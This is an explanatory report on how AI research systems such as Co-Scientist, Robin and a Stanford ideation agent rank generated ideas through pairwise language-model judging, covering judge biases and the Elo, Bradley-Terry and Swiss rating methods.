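# Tournament ranking of AI-generated research ideas

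## What an idea tournament is and what it is meant to find

An idea tournament ranks candidate research ideas by comparing them two at a time and combining the results. A language model usually does the comparing. Google's Co-Scientist, which writes and refines scientific hypotheses, ranks its output this way, and so does *Robin* (2025), a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse that proposes drug treatments.

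These systems need a ranking because they write far more ideas than anyone can test. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Co-Scientist* (2026), reports that the system can explore thousands of research directions. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a language model write 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 per topic. The researchers expected only a small fraction of these to be any good, and they built a ranker to find the good ones.

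Testing ideas has not become as cheap as generating them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that as the cost of producing a hypothesis approaches zero, the bottleneck becomes the money, equipment and materials needed to check it. They expect better ranking before costly evaluation to be highly valuable. The bottleneck is tighter in some fields than in others. A group can often test a machine-learning idea entirely in software, while a new drug molecule may need a decade of trials.

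Co-Scientist's work on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, illustrates how ranking narrows the candidates that people choose from. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) restricted the system to a list of 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists saw 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five for laboratory testing. Three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish.

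Choosing which ideas to test differs from deciding which are true. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) distinguishes between generating ideas, pursuing some of them, and accepting them as knowledge. An idea tournament belongs to pursuit, where the resources needed to test an idea matter as well as its plausibility. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce complained that verification is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". An unlikely idea that takes a week to check may deserve testing before a nearly certain one that takes five years, so an idea can deserve to rank first and still turn out to be false.

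A research system has to make the same choice long before the laboratory, when it decides where to use its next token, tool call or simulation (*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, 2026). Co-Scientist writes new ideas from its top-ranked ones, so its ranking affects what it writes next as well as what people read.

### Four ideas, six matches

An invented example shows the mechanics. A plant-science group wants to know why a variety of wheat yields less after warm nights, and it has growth chambers for one experiment this season. A language model proposes four explanations:

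- A: warm nights make the plant respire faster, so it burns sugar that would have gone into the grain.
- B: warm nights shorten the period in which the grain fills.
- C: warm nights favour a root fungus that weakens the plant.
- D: warm nights disturb the plant's internal clock, so its leaf pores open at the wrong hours.

Each idea comes with a page of reasoning and a plan for an experiment. The judge is a language model, possibly the same one that wrote the ideas. In each match, it reads two of the pages along with a list of criteria and names the better idea. Comparing every pair of four ideas takes six matches. Suppose D wins all three of its matches, A beats B and C, and B beats C. The simplest rating is the number of wins, which gives D three, A two, B one and C none. The group reads D's page first and, if it trusts the ranking, books the chambers for D.

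With 200 ideas there would be 19,900 pairs, so larger tournaments play only some of the matches and use ratings that account for each opponent's strength. In a tournament of any size, a rating only places an idea relative to the others in its pool. Four brilliant explanations would produce the same ratings of three, two, one and zero as four hopeless ones. If the model never proposed the real cause, all four explanations are wrong, including D, which has the highest rating.

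### Why pairs and not marks out of ten

Asking the judge to mark each idea out of ten would be simpler, and 200 ideas would take 200 readings. Designers avoid this mainly because the scale is unstable and coarse. Two readers can give the same idea a seven and a five, and many decent ideas end up with the same mark.

Experiments on people support the first reason. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) gave seven tasks to online workers, with 100 workers for each task. Some workers, picked at random, answered with numbers, such as the distance between two cities. The others made comparisons, such as choosing which of two pairs of cities was further apart. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. Direct comparison had fewer errors in all seven tasks and took less time. For distances, the error rate was 17%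 with direct comparison and 46% with numbers. In the task most like judging ideas, workers rated advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, and the rates were 29% and 31%. Taglines have no right answer, so those two figures measure disagreement between workers. A comparison yields only one bit of information, which is less than a number yields, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparing only when its error rate is low enough to make up for that.

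Language models have shown a similar pattern. Using 1,200 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, Si and colleagues found that models were poorly calibrated when predicting a paper's score or acceptance directly. But when given one accepted and one rejected paper, both rewritten as project proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides the strongest figures in favour of comparing answers in pairs. In it, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and 60% of the pairs tied. When it compared the two answers directly, 3.9% tied. Separate scoring captured 21.1% of the possible gain over a random pick, while direct comparison captured 61.2%. When separate scores tied but the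 reference scores favoured one answer, direct comparison found the better answer 78.5% of the time, so the model could distinguish many answers that it had scored equally.

This is good evidence for comparing pairs, but it has limits for tournaments. Five hundred of the pairs set a normal answer against a deliberately unhelpful one, which inflates the overall result. When Landesberg strictly accounted for compute in picking the best of four answers, a full round of comparisons did worse than plain scores. These results also come from chatbot answers rather than research ideas. When Si and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 on the research ideas from their study, it matched expert reviewers 53.3% of the time by comparing and 51.7% by scoring, where guessing gives 50%. Comparing had almost no advantage over scoring there, though the model dates from 2024.

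There is also evidence that judges are more likely to see a difference in quality that isn't there when they compare answers than when they score them separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer a judge had liked less and rewrote it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without improving its content. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers and in 9% when it scored them. In a second test, both answers followed their instructions equally well. Depending on the model, separate scoring produced ties in 85 to 93% of those pairs, and direct comparison in 2 to 7%. Yagubyan (2026) found something similar in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a small study of two older OpenAI models. The models regularly named a winner between answers whose average marks differed by less than half a point out of ten,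 and 13.6% of repeated verdicts disagreed with the one the same model gave most often.

Landesberg and Tripathi et al. both studied judges that nearly always name a winner. They reached different recommendations largely because they used different pairs. Forcing a choice revealed the better answer when there was one, but otherwise the judge chose based on tone. A pool of research ideas will contain both kinds of pair. Pairs with no better idea are probably more common near the top of the ranking, where the weak ideas have dropped out and the remaining ones are close, so a win there is poor evidence of a difference in quality.

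### What "better" covers

In the wheat example, A is close to textbook physiology, so it is probably at least partly right, and it is easy to measure. D has less evidence behind it, but if true it would be a new finding that plant breeders would care about. Which idea is better depends on the judge's criteria.

An idea's merit depends on whether it is true (or, for a method, whether it works), whether it is new, and whether it would matter. Anyone choosing an experiment also has to consider feasibility, which depends as much on the laboratory's resources as on the idea.

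Researchers give these parts very different weights. In the study by Si and colleagues, 79 language-technology researchers scored ideas on novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and also gave an overall score. The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none) and novelty (0.73), a little less with expected effectiveness (0.64), and hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

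Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found a different order. They asked 6,749 scientists, mostly in biology and medicine, to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the research questions in the scientists' own papers. The scientists' willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended most on how probable it seemed, which had a weight of 0.31 in the statistical model, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The two studies asked different questions and used different statistics, so their figures are not directly comparable. Even so, a judge with the first group's preferences would probably choose D for the growth chambers, while one with the second group's would probably choose A.

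The parts can also conflict. In the same survey, hypotheses that resembled the scientist's own looked more probable and feasible but less novel.

Co-Scientist's default criteria are fit with the research goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety, but each match ends with one winner, and the rating does not show which criterion decided it. Designers can instead ask for a verdict on each criterion and keep the results separate. This looks workable, because Bao and colleagues trained a model on the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability together, and it lost no accuracy on any of the three.

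### The rating, the write-up and the idea

A rating is a proxy, which people use when they can't yet measure what they care about. The plant scientists want to know what is happening in their wheat, but they have only D's three wins. Co-Scientist's matches produce an Elo rating, a type of score used in chess, which Gottweis and colleagues describe as "auto-evaluated and not based on independent ground truth".

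A proxy can work well, as exam results often do for knowledge, but the evidence that it works has to come from outside it. Playing more matches measures the judge's preferences more precisely but doesn't show that they are the right ones. Expert opinion is the obvious outside check, though it is also a proxy, and a noisy one for untested ideas. Si and colleagues split their reviewers into two groups and tested whether both would sort the same ideas into the top and bottom quarters. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

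An idea's rating can depend on how it is written up as well as on its merit. Si and colleagues distinguish the idea, the write-up that communicates it, and the evaluation of the write-up. A judge reads only the write-up. Presentation is whatever could change in the write-up without changing the idea, such as length, detail, tone or order. If D beats A with a write-up that is twice as long and ends in a confident numbered protocol, it may have won because of its presentation. In the Stanford study, the AI's proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, although both followed the same template. The researchers had a model rewrite every proposal in one style before review, and one of them checked by hand that the rewrites preserved the content of the human ideas.

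*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports controlled tests that varied the style of research ideas. Style strongly affected general-purpose judges' scores, most of all for clarity and then for feasibility. The effect on clarity is not very surprising, since clarity is a property of the writing. The effect on feasibility is more troubling, and a likely explanation is that a detailed plan reads like a workable one. Detail from a human author is at least some sign of work done, but a language model can supply it just as easily for a bad idea as for a good one.

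### Ranking ideas and ranking models

Pairwise comparisons can also rank methods of producing ideas. *Chain of Ideas* (2024), a paper on an idea-writing system from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, introduced an evaluation called Idea Arena, which compared ideas from five automated systems and from real papers. For each of 50 topics, GPT-4o judged the ideas in pairs, in both orders, on novelty, significance, clarity, feasibility and expected effectiveness. The wins and losses gave each method an Elo rating. GPT-4o and human researchers picked the same winner 70.8% of the time. *Ideation Arena* (2026) similarly turns experts' votes into ratings of models. The Chain of Ideas system also ran such comparisons internally to choose one of its own drafts before planning an experiment, and that internal step is what this report calls an idea tournament.

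A leaderboard can work with a less accurate judge than a laboratory needs when it picks one idea. Over 50 topics, random mistakes in single matches tend to cancel out, though a consistent bias toward long proposals does not and will favor a wordy method every time. A laboratory making a single choice can't average out mistakes, and if the judge was wrong about D and A, the laboratory loses a season's work. Landesberg measured a similar gap on chatbot answers. Across 5,000 prompts, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but among answers to the same prompt the correlation was 0.27. Picking the best of four answers by the judge's scores captured only 21% of the gain that perfect choice would have brought. A judge's good record in comparing systems is therefore weak evidence that it can choose well within one pool.

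The plant scientists' top-rated idea is D, which is about leaf pores. They know that one judge, using one set of criteria, preferred its write-up to three others. They want to know whether D is a better use of the chambers than A, and eventually whether it is true. How strongly does a high rating support either conclusion?

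## How three published systems run their tournaments

An idea's rating depends partly on which ideas it met, what the judge read, and whether the system rewrote ideas between matches. The published descriptions of the Stanford agent, Co-Scientist and Robin are detailed enough for a reader to reconstruct most of these procedures. All three systems compare ideas in matches, but their tournaments otherwise have little in common.

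### Stanford: five Swiss rounds

Si and colleagues built their agent in 2024 to supply the AI side of an experiment comparing AI ideas with human ones. They kept it simple on purpose. One model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the ideas and later judged them. For each topic, the recipe is:

1. Gather papers. The model searches Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and stops at 120 papers. It scores each from 1 to 10 on whether it fits the topic, reports experiments and could inspire new projects.
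2. Write 4,000 seed ideas. The prompt contains six example ideas, ten papers drawn at random from the high scorers, and the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction to avoid repeating them.
3. Drop duplicates. A small embedding model turns each idea into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the program treats two ideas as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. About 5% of the ideas survive, so the instruction not to repeat evidently had little effect.
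4. Play five rounds. In each round, every proposal meets another with a similar number of points, and the winner gains one point.
5. Sort the proposals by points, from five down to zero, and take the top ones.

In the wheat example, suppose the first round of a Swiss tournament pairs D with C and A with B, and D and A win. In the second round the two winners meet and D beats A, while B beats C. After these four matches D has two points, A and B have one each, and C has none. A and B are tied even though A beat B, whereas playing all six matches would have put A ahead.

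With 200 ideas the saving is much larger, since five rounds take 500 of the 19,900 possible matches. But more ideas also tie. Each round roughly halves the number of unbeaten ideas, so about six finish with five points and about 31 with four. Picking a top ten then requires a way to choose among those 31, such as running extra matches or comparing the strength of the opponents each idea has faced.

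Si and colleagues chose five rounds by trying the ranker on their 1,200 conference submissions, which already had review scores. After each number of rounds, they compared the average review score of the ten highest-ranked papers with that of the ten lowest:

| Average review score | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-ranked papers | 6.28 | 6.14 | 5.83 | 5.94 | 6.42 | 6.11 |
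| Ten lowest-ranked papers | 5.72 | 5.24 | 4.86 | 4.99 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Gap | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.30 |

The gap is widest at five rounds, but this is weak evidence that five is the best number, because each average covers only ten papers and there is no obvious reason why a sixth round of evidence should make a ranking worse. Ties add to the noise. After one round, 600 papers share the top score, so the choice of "top ten" among them is almost arbitrary, and about 37 papers are still unbeaten after five rounds. Between one round and five (the first two rows), the top ten improved by 0.14 points while the bottom ten fell by 1.03. On this test the tournament was much better at finding weak papers than at finding the best ones, which is the main purpose of an idea tournament.

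Si and colleagues chose their judge by comparing models on the same conference data. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus picked the accepted paper 61.1% and 63.5% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the model they chose. Giving the model worked examples or asking it to reason step by step brought no significant gain, so the final judge used a plain prompt.

The tournament is the last step of the process, so its results don't go back to the generator and the winning ideas aren't revised. For the main comparison, the top-ranked proposals went to human reviewers. Because the researchers doubted their ranker, the first author also picked a second set by hand from the same pool. Only 17 of the 49 ideas in that set were also in the ranker's set.

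### Co-Scientist: a tournament that keeps running

Co-Scientist consists of several "agents", copies of a language model with different instructions and tools, and a Supervisor agent that hands out tasks from a queue. The agents write, review and rewrite ideas while matches are under way, so the tournament has no rounds and no fixed list of entrants. Gottweis and colleagues, who posted a preprint in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in May 2026, used Gemini 2.0 models for every agent. The same family of models therefore both wrote and judged the ideas, as at Stanford.

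A run begins when a scientist describes a research goal, in anything from one sentence to a long document with papers attached. The system turns this into a configuration that lists preferences, constraints and judging criteria. A scientist can change the criteria, so two laboratories with the same question may get different rankings from the same pool of ideas.

The Generation agent then writes the first ideas. It searches the literature, simulates debates between experts, and looks for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were true.

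An idea has to pass a review before it enters the tournament. The Reflection agent first reads it without any tools and discards it if it has obvious flaws. Ideas that pass get a full review with a literature search. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the reviewer ideas that other people had already published, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. A judge relying on the reviews done without search would have treated old ideas as new. Other reviews break an idea into its assumptions and check each separately, or simulate the proposed experiment step by step to see where it could fail.

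The idea enters the tournament with a rating of 1,200, like every new idea. Each match changes the ratings of both ideas, and a surprising result changes them more. The starting value is a convention, since adding 300 to every rating would not change the ranking. The update constant matters more because it sets how far one result can move a rating, but the Methods section of the *Nature* paper doesn't give its value. Google has kept the source code private but published the tournament's pseudocode and the prompts in the supplement.

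#### Which ideas meet, and how

The model compares top-ranked ideas by simulating a scientific debate over several turns, focused on novelty, correctness and testability, before it picks a winner. It compares lower-ranked ideas in a single turn. In Google's own tests, the model ranked high-quality ideas more accurately with the debate prompt than with a simple comparison prompt, and showed less position bias.

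Reserving debates for the top-ranked ideas saves a lot of computation and puts the careful matches where the ideas are closest. But the quick matches largely decide which ideas get a debate. A good idea with a dull write-up can lose two quick matches and stay low in the ranking, where every match is quick.

A Proximity agent measures how similar the ideas are, and the system is more likely to pair similar ones. It also gives new and top-ranked ideas priority for matches. In the wheat example, a new variant of D would soon play D itself, while C would wait.

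Pairing similar ideas makes each match easier to interpret. If two proposals both blame the plant's internal clock, the judge can compare their reasoning and experiments without also weighing plant clocks against fungi. Gottweis and colleagues found that the similarity scores correlated strongly with differences in quality, so these matches should also tend to be close. The drawback is that fewer matches compare ideas from different groups. If the generator writes ten versions of the fungus explanation and they mostly play each other, the best of them will win often and rise in the ranking, even if all ten are poor. Only matches against other groups can bring it back down. Co-Scientist makes similar pairings more likely but still allows others, and a designer who copies it should check how many matches are between groups.

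An idea that arrives late starts at 1,200, a rating that carries no information about the idea until it has played a few matches. Giving newcomers priority solves this problem, which the Stanford tournament never had. Giving leaders priority concentrates matches in the part of the ranking that people will read. Together, the two rules leave ideas in the middle with fewer matches and less reliable ratings.

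#### Refinement

While matches continue, the Evolution agent writes new ideas based on the leading ones. It can combine the best parts of several, search for papers that fill a gap in the reasoning, repair a faulty assumption, make an experiment more practical, or simplify a hypothesis to make it easier to test. It can also write ideas that deliberately differ from the existing ones.

The agent adds ideas without replacing existing ones. If it rewrites D as D2, D2 enters with a rating of 1,200 and has to win its own matches, while D keeps its rating and place. Gottweis and colleagues chose this rule to protect good ideas from flawed improvements. If D2 is worse, it should lose, and the laboratory still has D.

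This works as long as the judge can tell that D2 is worse. Some of the agent's changes, such as adding supporting detail from the literature, may improve the write-up but not the idea, and that would still count as a win in the tournament.

#### Meta-review

A Meta-review agent reads the reviews and the debates from the matches, looks for patterns in why ideas win and lose, and writes a critique. The system appends this critique to the other agents' prompts for the next iteration, without retraining any model.

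Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for a drug against ALS, a disease of the nervous system. Suppose 90% of the reviews include the concern that a candidate may not cross from the blood into the brain. The system adds this problem to the critique and checks for it in every later review. The generator can also use the critique to avoid proposing such drugs.

The measured benefit is modest so far. The researchers tested how well reviews could separate correct from incorrect answers, measured by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the meta-review, the AUC rose from 0.521 to 0.597 on a dataset they had built, and from 0.629 to 0.634 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The tests did not measure whether the loop leads to better research ideas.

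The design also carries a risk, which its builders recognised. A summary of why ideas win matches depends on the judge's preferences as well as on the ideas. If the judge tends to favour proposals with elaborate protocols, the critique may lead the generator to write them. The Generation agent uses the feedback selectively to avoid fitting its ideas too closely to the critiques.

The Supervisor also keeps statistics on the tournament, including how well new ideas do against rewritten ones, and uses these statistics to decide which agents to run more often and when to stop.

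#### What the scientist does

During a run, scientists can change the goal, write reviews, or enter their own ideas in the same tournament, which the system can combine with its own. When the run ends, they get the ranked list and a research overview that the Meta-review agent writes from the top ideas. In the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour on the initial prompt and about three hours reviewing the output and choosing what to test.

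Google presented the tournament as a central part of the system throughout the spring of 2026. In May, Google DeepMind described how the system ranks ideas repeatedly while adding new knowledge, and Meares (2026), in *4 ways researchers are collaborating with Co-Scientist to solve big problems*, placed the tournament between generating ideas and refining them. Its role in the next version is less clear. Schmidgall (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, describes a special configuration that also takes part in experiments, for example by designing a chemical route for a semi-automated reactor that grows thin materials. The abstract covers hypotheses, experiments and writing papers but doesn't mention a tournament. The configuration may still use one to choose between hypotheses, or laboratory results may have partly replaced it.

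### Robin: every pair, or 300 of them

FutureHouse posted a preprint describing Robin in May 2025 and published the work in *Nature* a year later. The procedure in the preprint is easier to copy than Google's. Robin began as an agent that chose its own next step, but it nearly always called its tools in the same order, so the researchers rewrote it as a notebook that runs the steps in a set order.

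The user enters the name of a disease, and Robin runs two tournaments. The first chooses an assay, which is a laboratory test that shows whether a drug has the desired effect on cells. The second ranks drugs to try in that assay. For dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, the steps were:

1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms of the disease, each with an assay to go with it.
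2. A literature-search agent wrote a report on each assay.
3. The judge compared all 45 pairs of reports. The winning assay measured how well cells from the back of the eye clear away debris.
4. Robin reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might improve this clearing.
5. Another search agent wrote a detailed report on each drug.
6. The judge compared 300 randomly chosen pairs of drugs, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into a ranking.

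Robin compares every pair of candidates up to a limit of 300 matches, which is exactly enough for 25 candidates. For larger pools, it compares 300 random pairs. With 30 drugs there are 435 pairs, so the tournament covers 69% of them and each drug is in about 20 matches, compared with five at Stanford. With 200 ideas, though, each would be in an average of only three matches, so anyone who adapts Robin for a bigger pool should raise the limit.

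Random pairing uses many matches to compare strong candidates with very weak ones. But because no match depends on an earlier result, a program can run all 300 matches at once, and an early mistake by the judge doesn't affect which drugs are compared later.

The assay tournament probably deserves more attention than it gets, because Robin carries only its top-ranked assay forward and that choice determines which drugs it proposes. If the judge picks the wrong assay, all 30 drugs will have been proposed to suit it, whereas a small error in ranking the drugs may only move a good one from third to sixth. People still had some control at this point in the study. The FutureHouse researchers kept the assay but replaced the suggested material with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get.

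#### A judge prompt written from experts' choices

Robin uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write hypotheses and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge them. Using a different model as the judge reduces the risk of a model favouring its own writing style or overlooking its own errors, though two language models may still share many stylistic preferences and blind spots.

FutureHouse asked experts to compare pairs of Robin's drug proposals. FutureHouse then gave the results to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had the model write a judging prompt intended to produce similar choices. Experts therefore didn't have to write down their criteria, which is often harder than saying which of two proposals they prefer.

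The prompt asks for the drug most likely to succeed both in the experiment and eventually as a therapy. It then sets out the criteria in order:

- Supporting evidence comes first, especially from animals or patients with the disease or a related one. Known failures count heavily against a drug.
- The mechanism should be clear, plausible and close to the root of the disease.
- Safety is also a high priority, and drugs with a good record in patients have an advantage.
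- The experiment should be feasible, and the drug has to be able to reach the right tissue.
- Novelty counts only when the evidence and safety are good enough.

This judge is cautious and would very likely choose A over D in the wheat example. That suits a group looking for a drug it can test next month. The prompt would be a poor choice for a group looking for surprising biology, even though it was written from experts' decisions. The finished judge's top choices overlapped well with the experts' own, as one would hope given the source of the prompt.

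The assay judge has a different prompt, which tells it to favour tests that are simple, quick and biologically relevant, and to disregard "the persuasive quality or wording of the proposal documents". The judge has to write an analysis and its reasons before naming a winner and a loser, and the format doesn't allow ties.

The assay judge is instructed not to be persuaded, but the prompt one step earlier tells the search agent to "make a compelling argument" that the assay reflects a central part of the disease. The drug judge's prompt has no warning about persuasion. Robin has a better safeguard against differences in presentation, because the same search agent writes every drug report under the same five headings and has to include weaknesses as well as strengths. The judge is therefore less likely to favour a drug for having a better-organised report.

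#### Feedback from the laboratory

Robin uses lab results to propose new drugs, rather than rewriting its winners and entering them again. The researchers tested the five top-ranked drugs on cells and uploaded the data, which an analysis agent processed. Robin used the agent's findings to propose another set of drugs, and the researchers then tested ten of them.

Robin and Co-Scientist both feed results back to their generators. Co-Scientist's generator gets the judge's verdicts, which are quick and easy to produce, while Robin's gets measurements from cells. The measurements take far longer, but only they can reveal that the judge was wrong about a drug.

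### Choosing between the designs

These choices are largely independent, so a designer can combine them. A group with 20 ideas could compare every pair, as Robin does, and still add refinement. A group with 200 could use Swiss rounds to remove the weak ideas and then compare all pairs among the best 25, for a total of about 800 matches. That seems a better use of matches than either method alone, because the Swiss rounds leave many ideas tied near the top.

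| Choice | System | What it does | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Stanford agent | Ideas with similar records meet, for five rounds | 500 matches are enough for 200 ideas |
| | Co-Scientist | Similar ideas tend to meet; new and leading ideas play first | Late arrivals soon get a meaningful rating |
| | Robin | All pairs up to 25 candidates, then 300 random pairs | Early mistakes do not affect later pairings |
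| Judge | Stanford agent | The generator's own model, with a plain prompt | Cheap, and its accuracy on conference papers is known |
| | Co-Scientist | The generator's own family of models, with debates for leading ideas | Most of the effort goes to the closest decisions |
| | Robin | Another company's model; for drugs, a prompt that reflects experts' choices | The drug criteria come from people in the field |
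| Feedback to the generator | Stanford agent | None | Researchers can test the ranker separately |
| | Co-Scientist | Rewrites of leading ideas, and critiques in the agents' prompts | The pool can develop without waiting for experiments |
| | Robin | Laboratory results | Can correct the judge's mistakes |
| Who picks from the list | Stanford agent | The ranking, with a separate set picked by a researcher | Shows how the ranker's choices differ from a person's |
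| | Co-Scientist | Scientists, after reviewing the top ideas | They know their laboratory and can reject a bad winner |
| | Robin | The ranking picks the assay; researchers decide which drugs to test | People control the spending on experiments |

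## Turning match results into a ranking

A tournament produces a list of verdicts, such as "D beat A" and "A beat B", which a rating method turns into a ranking. The Stanford agent counts wins, Co-Scientist updates Elo ratings, and Robin fits a Bradley-Terry model. These methods mostly produce the same ranking when there are many matches and the judge is consistent. But idea tournaments usually have few matches per idea and a judge whose verdicts sometimes conflict, so the choice of method can change which idea ranks first.

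### Elo: one match at a time

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed his system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. Before a match between ideas A and B, the system calculates A's expected score from the two ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Ra and Rb are the ratings, and E is the probability that A wins. After the match, A gets a new rating:

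R′ = R + K × (S − E)

S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. K is a constant that sets how far one match can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

If two newcomers start at 1,200 and K is 32, a common value in chess, each has an expected score of 0.5. The winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points and the loser drops 16, which puts them at 1,216 and 1,184. In a rematch, the leader has an expected score of about 0.55, so it would gain only about 14.5 points by winning but lose about 17.5 by losing.

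Only the gap between two ratings affects the prediction. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 means 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

If the leader loses the rematch, the ratings become 1,198.5 and 1,201.5, so the more recent winner is three points ahead even though each idea has won once. Longer winning streaks produce larger differences. If A beats B five times and B then beats A five times, B finishes about 50 points ahead. Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline. But an idea's write-up stays the same from match to match, so any effect of match order on its rating is noise.

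A high K brings a new idea's rating to its proper level quickly, but the rating never settles. With K at 32 and evenly matched opponents whose own ratings stay fixed, the rating keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 53 points, however many matches the idea plays. Cutting K to 8 halves that standard deviation, but the rating then takes about four times as many matches to reach its proper level.

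### Bradley-Terry: all matches at once

The Bradley-Terry model gives each idea a positive strength p. The probability that A beats B is:

P = pa / (pa + pb)

An idea with a strength of 2 should therefore beat an idea with a strength of 1 in two-thirds of their matches. Converting strength p to a rating R = 400 × log10(p) gives the same curve as Elo's. Doubling an idea's strength adds about 120 points to its rating, and multiplying it by ten adds 400.

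Bradley-Terry uses all the matches together to find the strengths that make the observed results most likely, so match order has no effect. A simple program can do this by starting every idea at a strength of 1. For each idea, it adds up 1/(own strength + opponent's strength) over all its matches, then divides the idea's wins by that sum to get its new strength. It repeats this until the strengths stop changing. At that point, every idea's expected number of wins equals its actual number. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an iteration of this kind to rate 21 language-model judges and then converted the strengths to the Elo scale.

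Suppose the wheat group's judge compares D with A nine times, with slightly different prompts, and D wins six. A also beats B six times out of nine, while D and B never meet. Strengths of 4 for D, 2 for A and 1 for B fit these results exactly. On a scale centred on 1,200, the ratings are 1,320 for D, 1,200 for A and 1,080 for B. The model also predicts that D would beat B 80% of the time.

Now suppose D and B play nine matches and D wins only five. No set of strengths fits all three results, and the best compromise is 1,253 for D, 1,200 for A and 1,147 for B. With these strengths, D's expected wins are 5.2 against A (it won six) and 5.8 against B (it won five), which add up to the correct total of 11. D's lead over A has dropped from 120 points to 53 because of matches that A didn't play in.

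This use of indirect evidence is the model's main advantage when many pairs have never met. If every pair has met equally often, the model gives the same order as counting wins.

Short tournaments can leave some ideas unbeaten, and the model's best estimate of their strength is then infinite. In the original wheat tournament, for example, D won all three of its matches, so a higher strength always fits its results better. Programs usually fix this by giving every idea an imaginary half win and half loss against an average opponent, or by an equivalent correction. Without one, the model can't rank the six or so ideas still unbeaten after five Swiss rounds with 200 ideas.

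If a system can read the probabilities behind the judge's answers, it can count a 70% preference as 0.7 of a win instead of rounding it up to a whole one. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) got more accurate estimates this way when they rated 20 chatbots in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

### Swiss points

A Swiss rating is just the number of wins, but the pairing usually makes a win in round five harder than a win in round one.

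The clear separation in points between unbeaten and winless ideas is not evidence that the judge can tell good ideas from bad ones. In each round, half of the ideas on each score win and half lose, so the pairing fixes in advance how many ideas finish on each score. With 200 ideas, a judge that tossed a coin would also produce about six unbeaten ideas and six winless ones.

To separate tied players, chess organisers often add up the points of each player's opponents. After two Swiss rounds in the wheat example, A and B had one point each. A had played D (two points) and B (one), for a total of three. B had played A (one) and C (none), for a total of one. The tie-break puts A ahead, which agrees with A's win over B.

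Swiss pairing can also place a new entry in an existing ranking. Xu and colleagues repeatedly match a new chatbot against one near its current estimated level, narrowing the range as in a binary search. This takes about eight opponents for a list of 200, and the resulting rankings agreed with human preferences almost as well as those from a full round of matches. However, each comparison averaged the judge's verdicts over a set of instructions. A match between two ideas may rest on a single verdict, and an early mistake would put the new idea in the wrong half of the list.

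### Which method to use

Elo suits a tournament in which ideas keep arriving, because every match updates the ratings and the scheduler can use them immediately. Swiss points are good for clearing weak ideas out of a large pool in few matches. Bradley-Terry is usually the best choice for the list that people will read, because it ignores match order and accounts for every opponent's strength.

The methods combine easily. A system can schedule its matches by Elo or Swiss points, save every result, and fit a Bradley-Terry model at the end. The fit takes seconds and needs no new verdicts.

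Comparing every idea with a single reference idea is a shortcut to avoid, because the ranking can depend on the reference. Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 chatbots by win rate against one fixed opponent, then repeated this with each chatbot as the opponent. On average, two of the resulting lists put only 61% of the chatbots in the same position.

### How uncertain a rating is

An idea that plays 20 evenly matched opponents wins 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 wins. One extra win raises its fitted rating by about 35 points, so the rating's standard error, meaning its typical error due to chance, is about 78 points. In general, the standard error is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of even matches.

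| Even matches per idea | Standard error of a rating | Gap between two equally strong ideas that chance exceeds one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 155 | 431 |
| 20 | 78 | 215 |
| 100 | 35 | 96 |
| 400 | 17 | 48 |

The gap between two ideas' ratings is less certain than either rating alone because it includes the errors in both. The calculation is rough for five matches, and it treats the opponents' strengths as known when they are also estimates. This matters little if each idea has met most of the others, but a lot if each has met only a few. Uneven matches provide less information because the stronger idea is expected to win. If an idea is rated 400 points above all its opponents, the standard error of its rating after 20 matches is 135 points.

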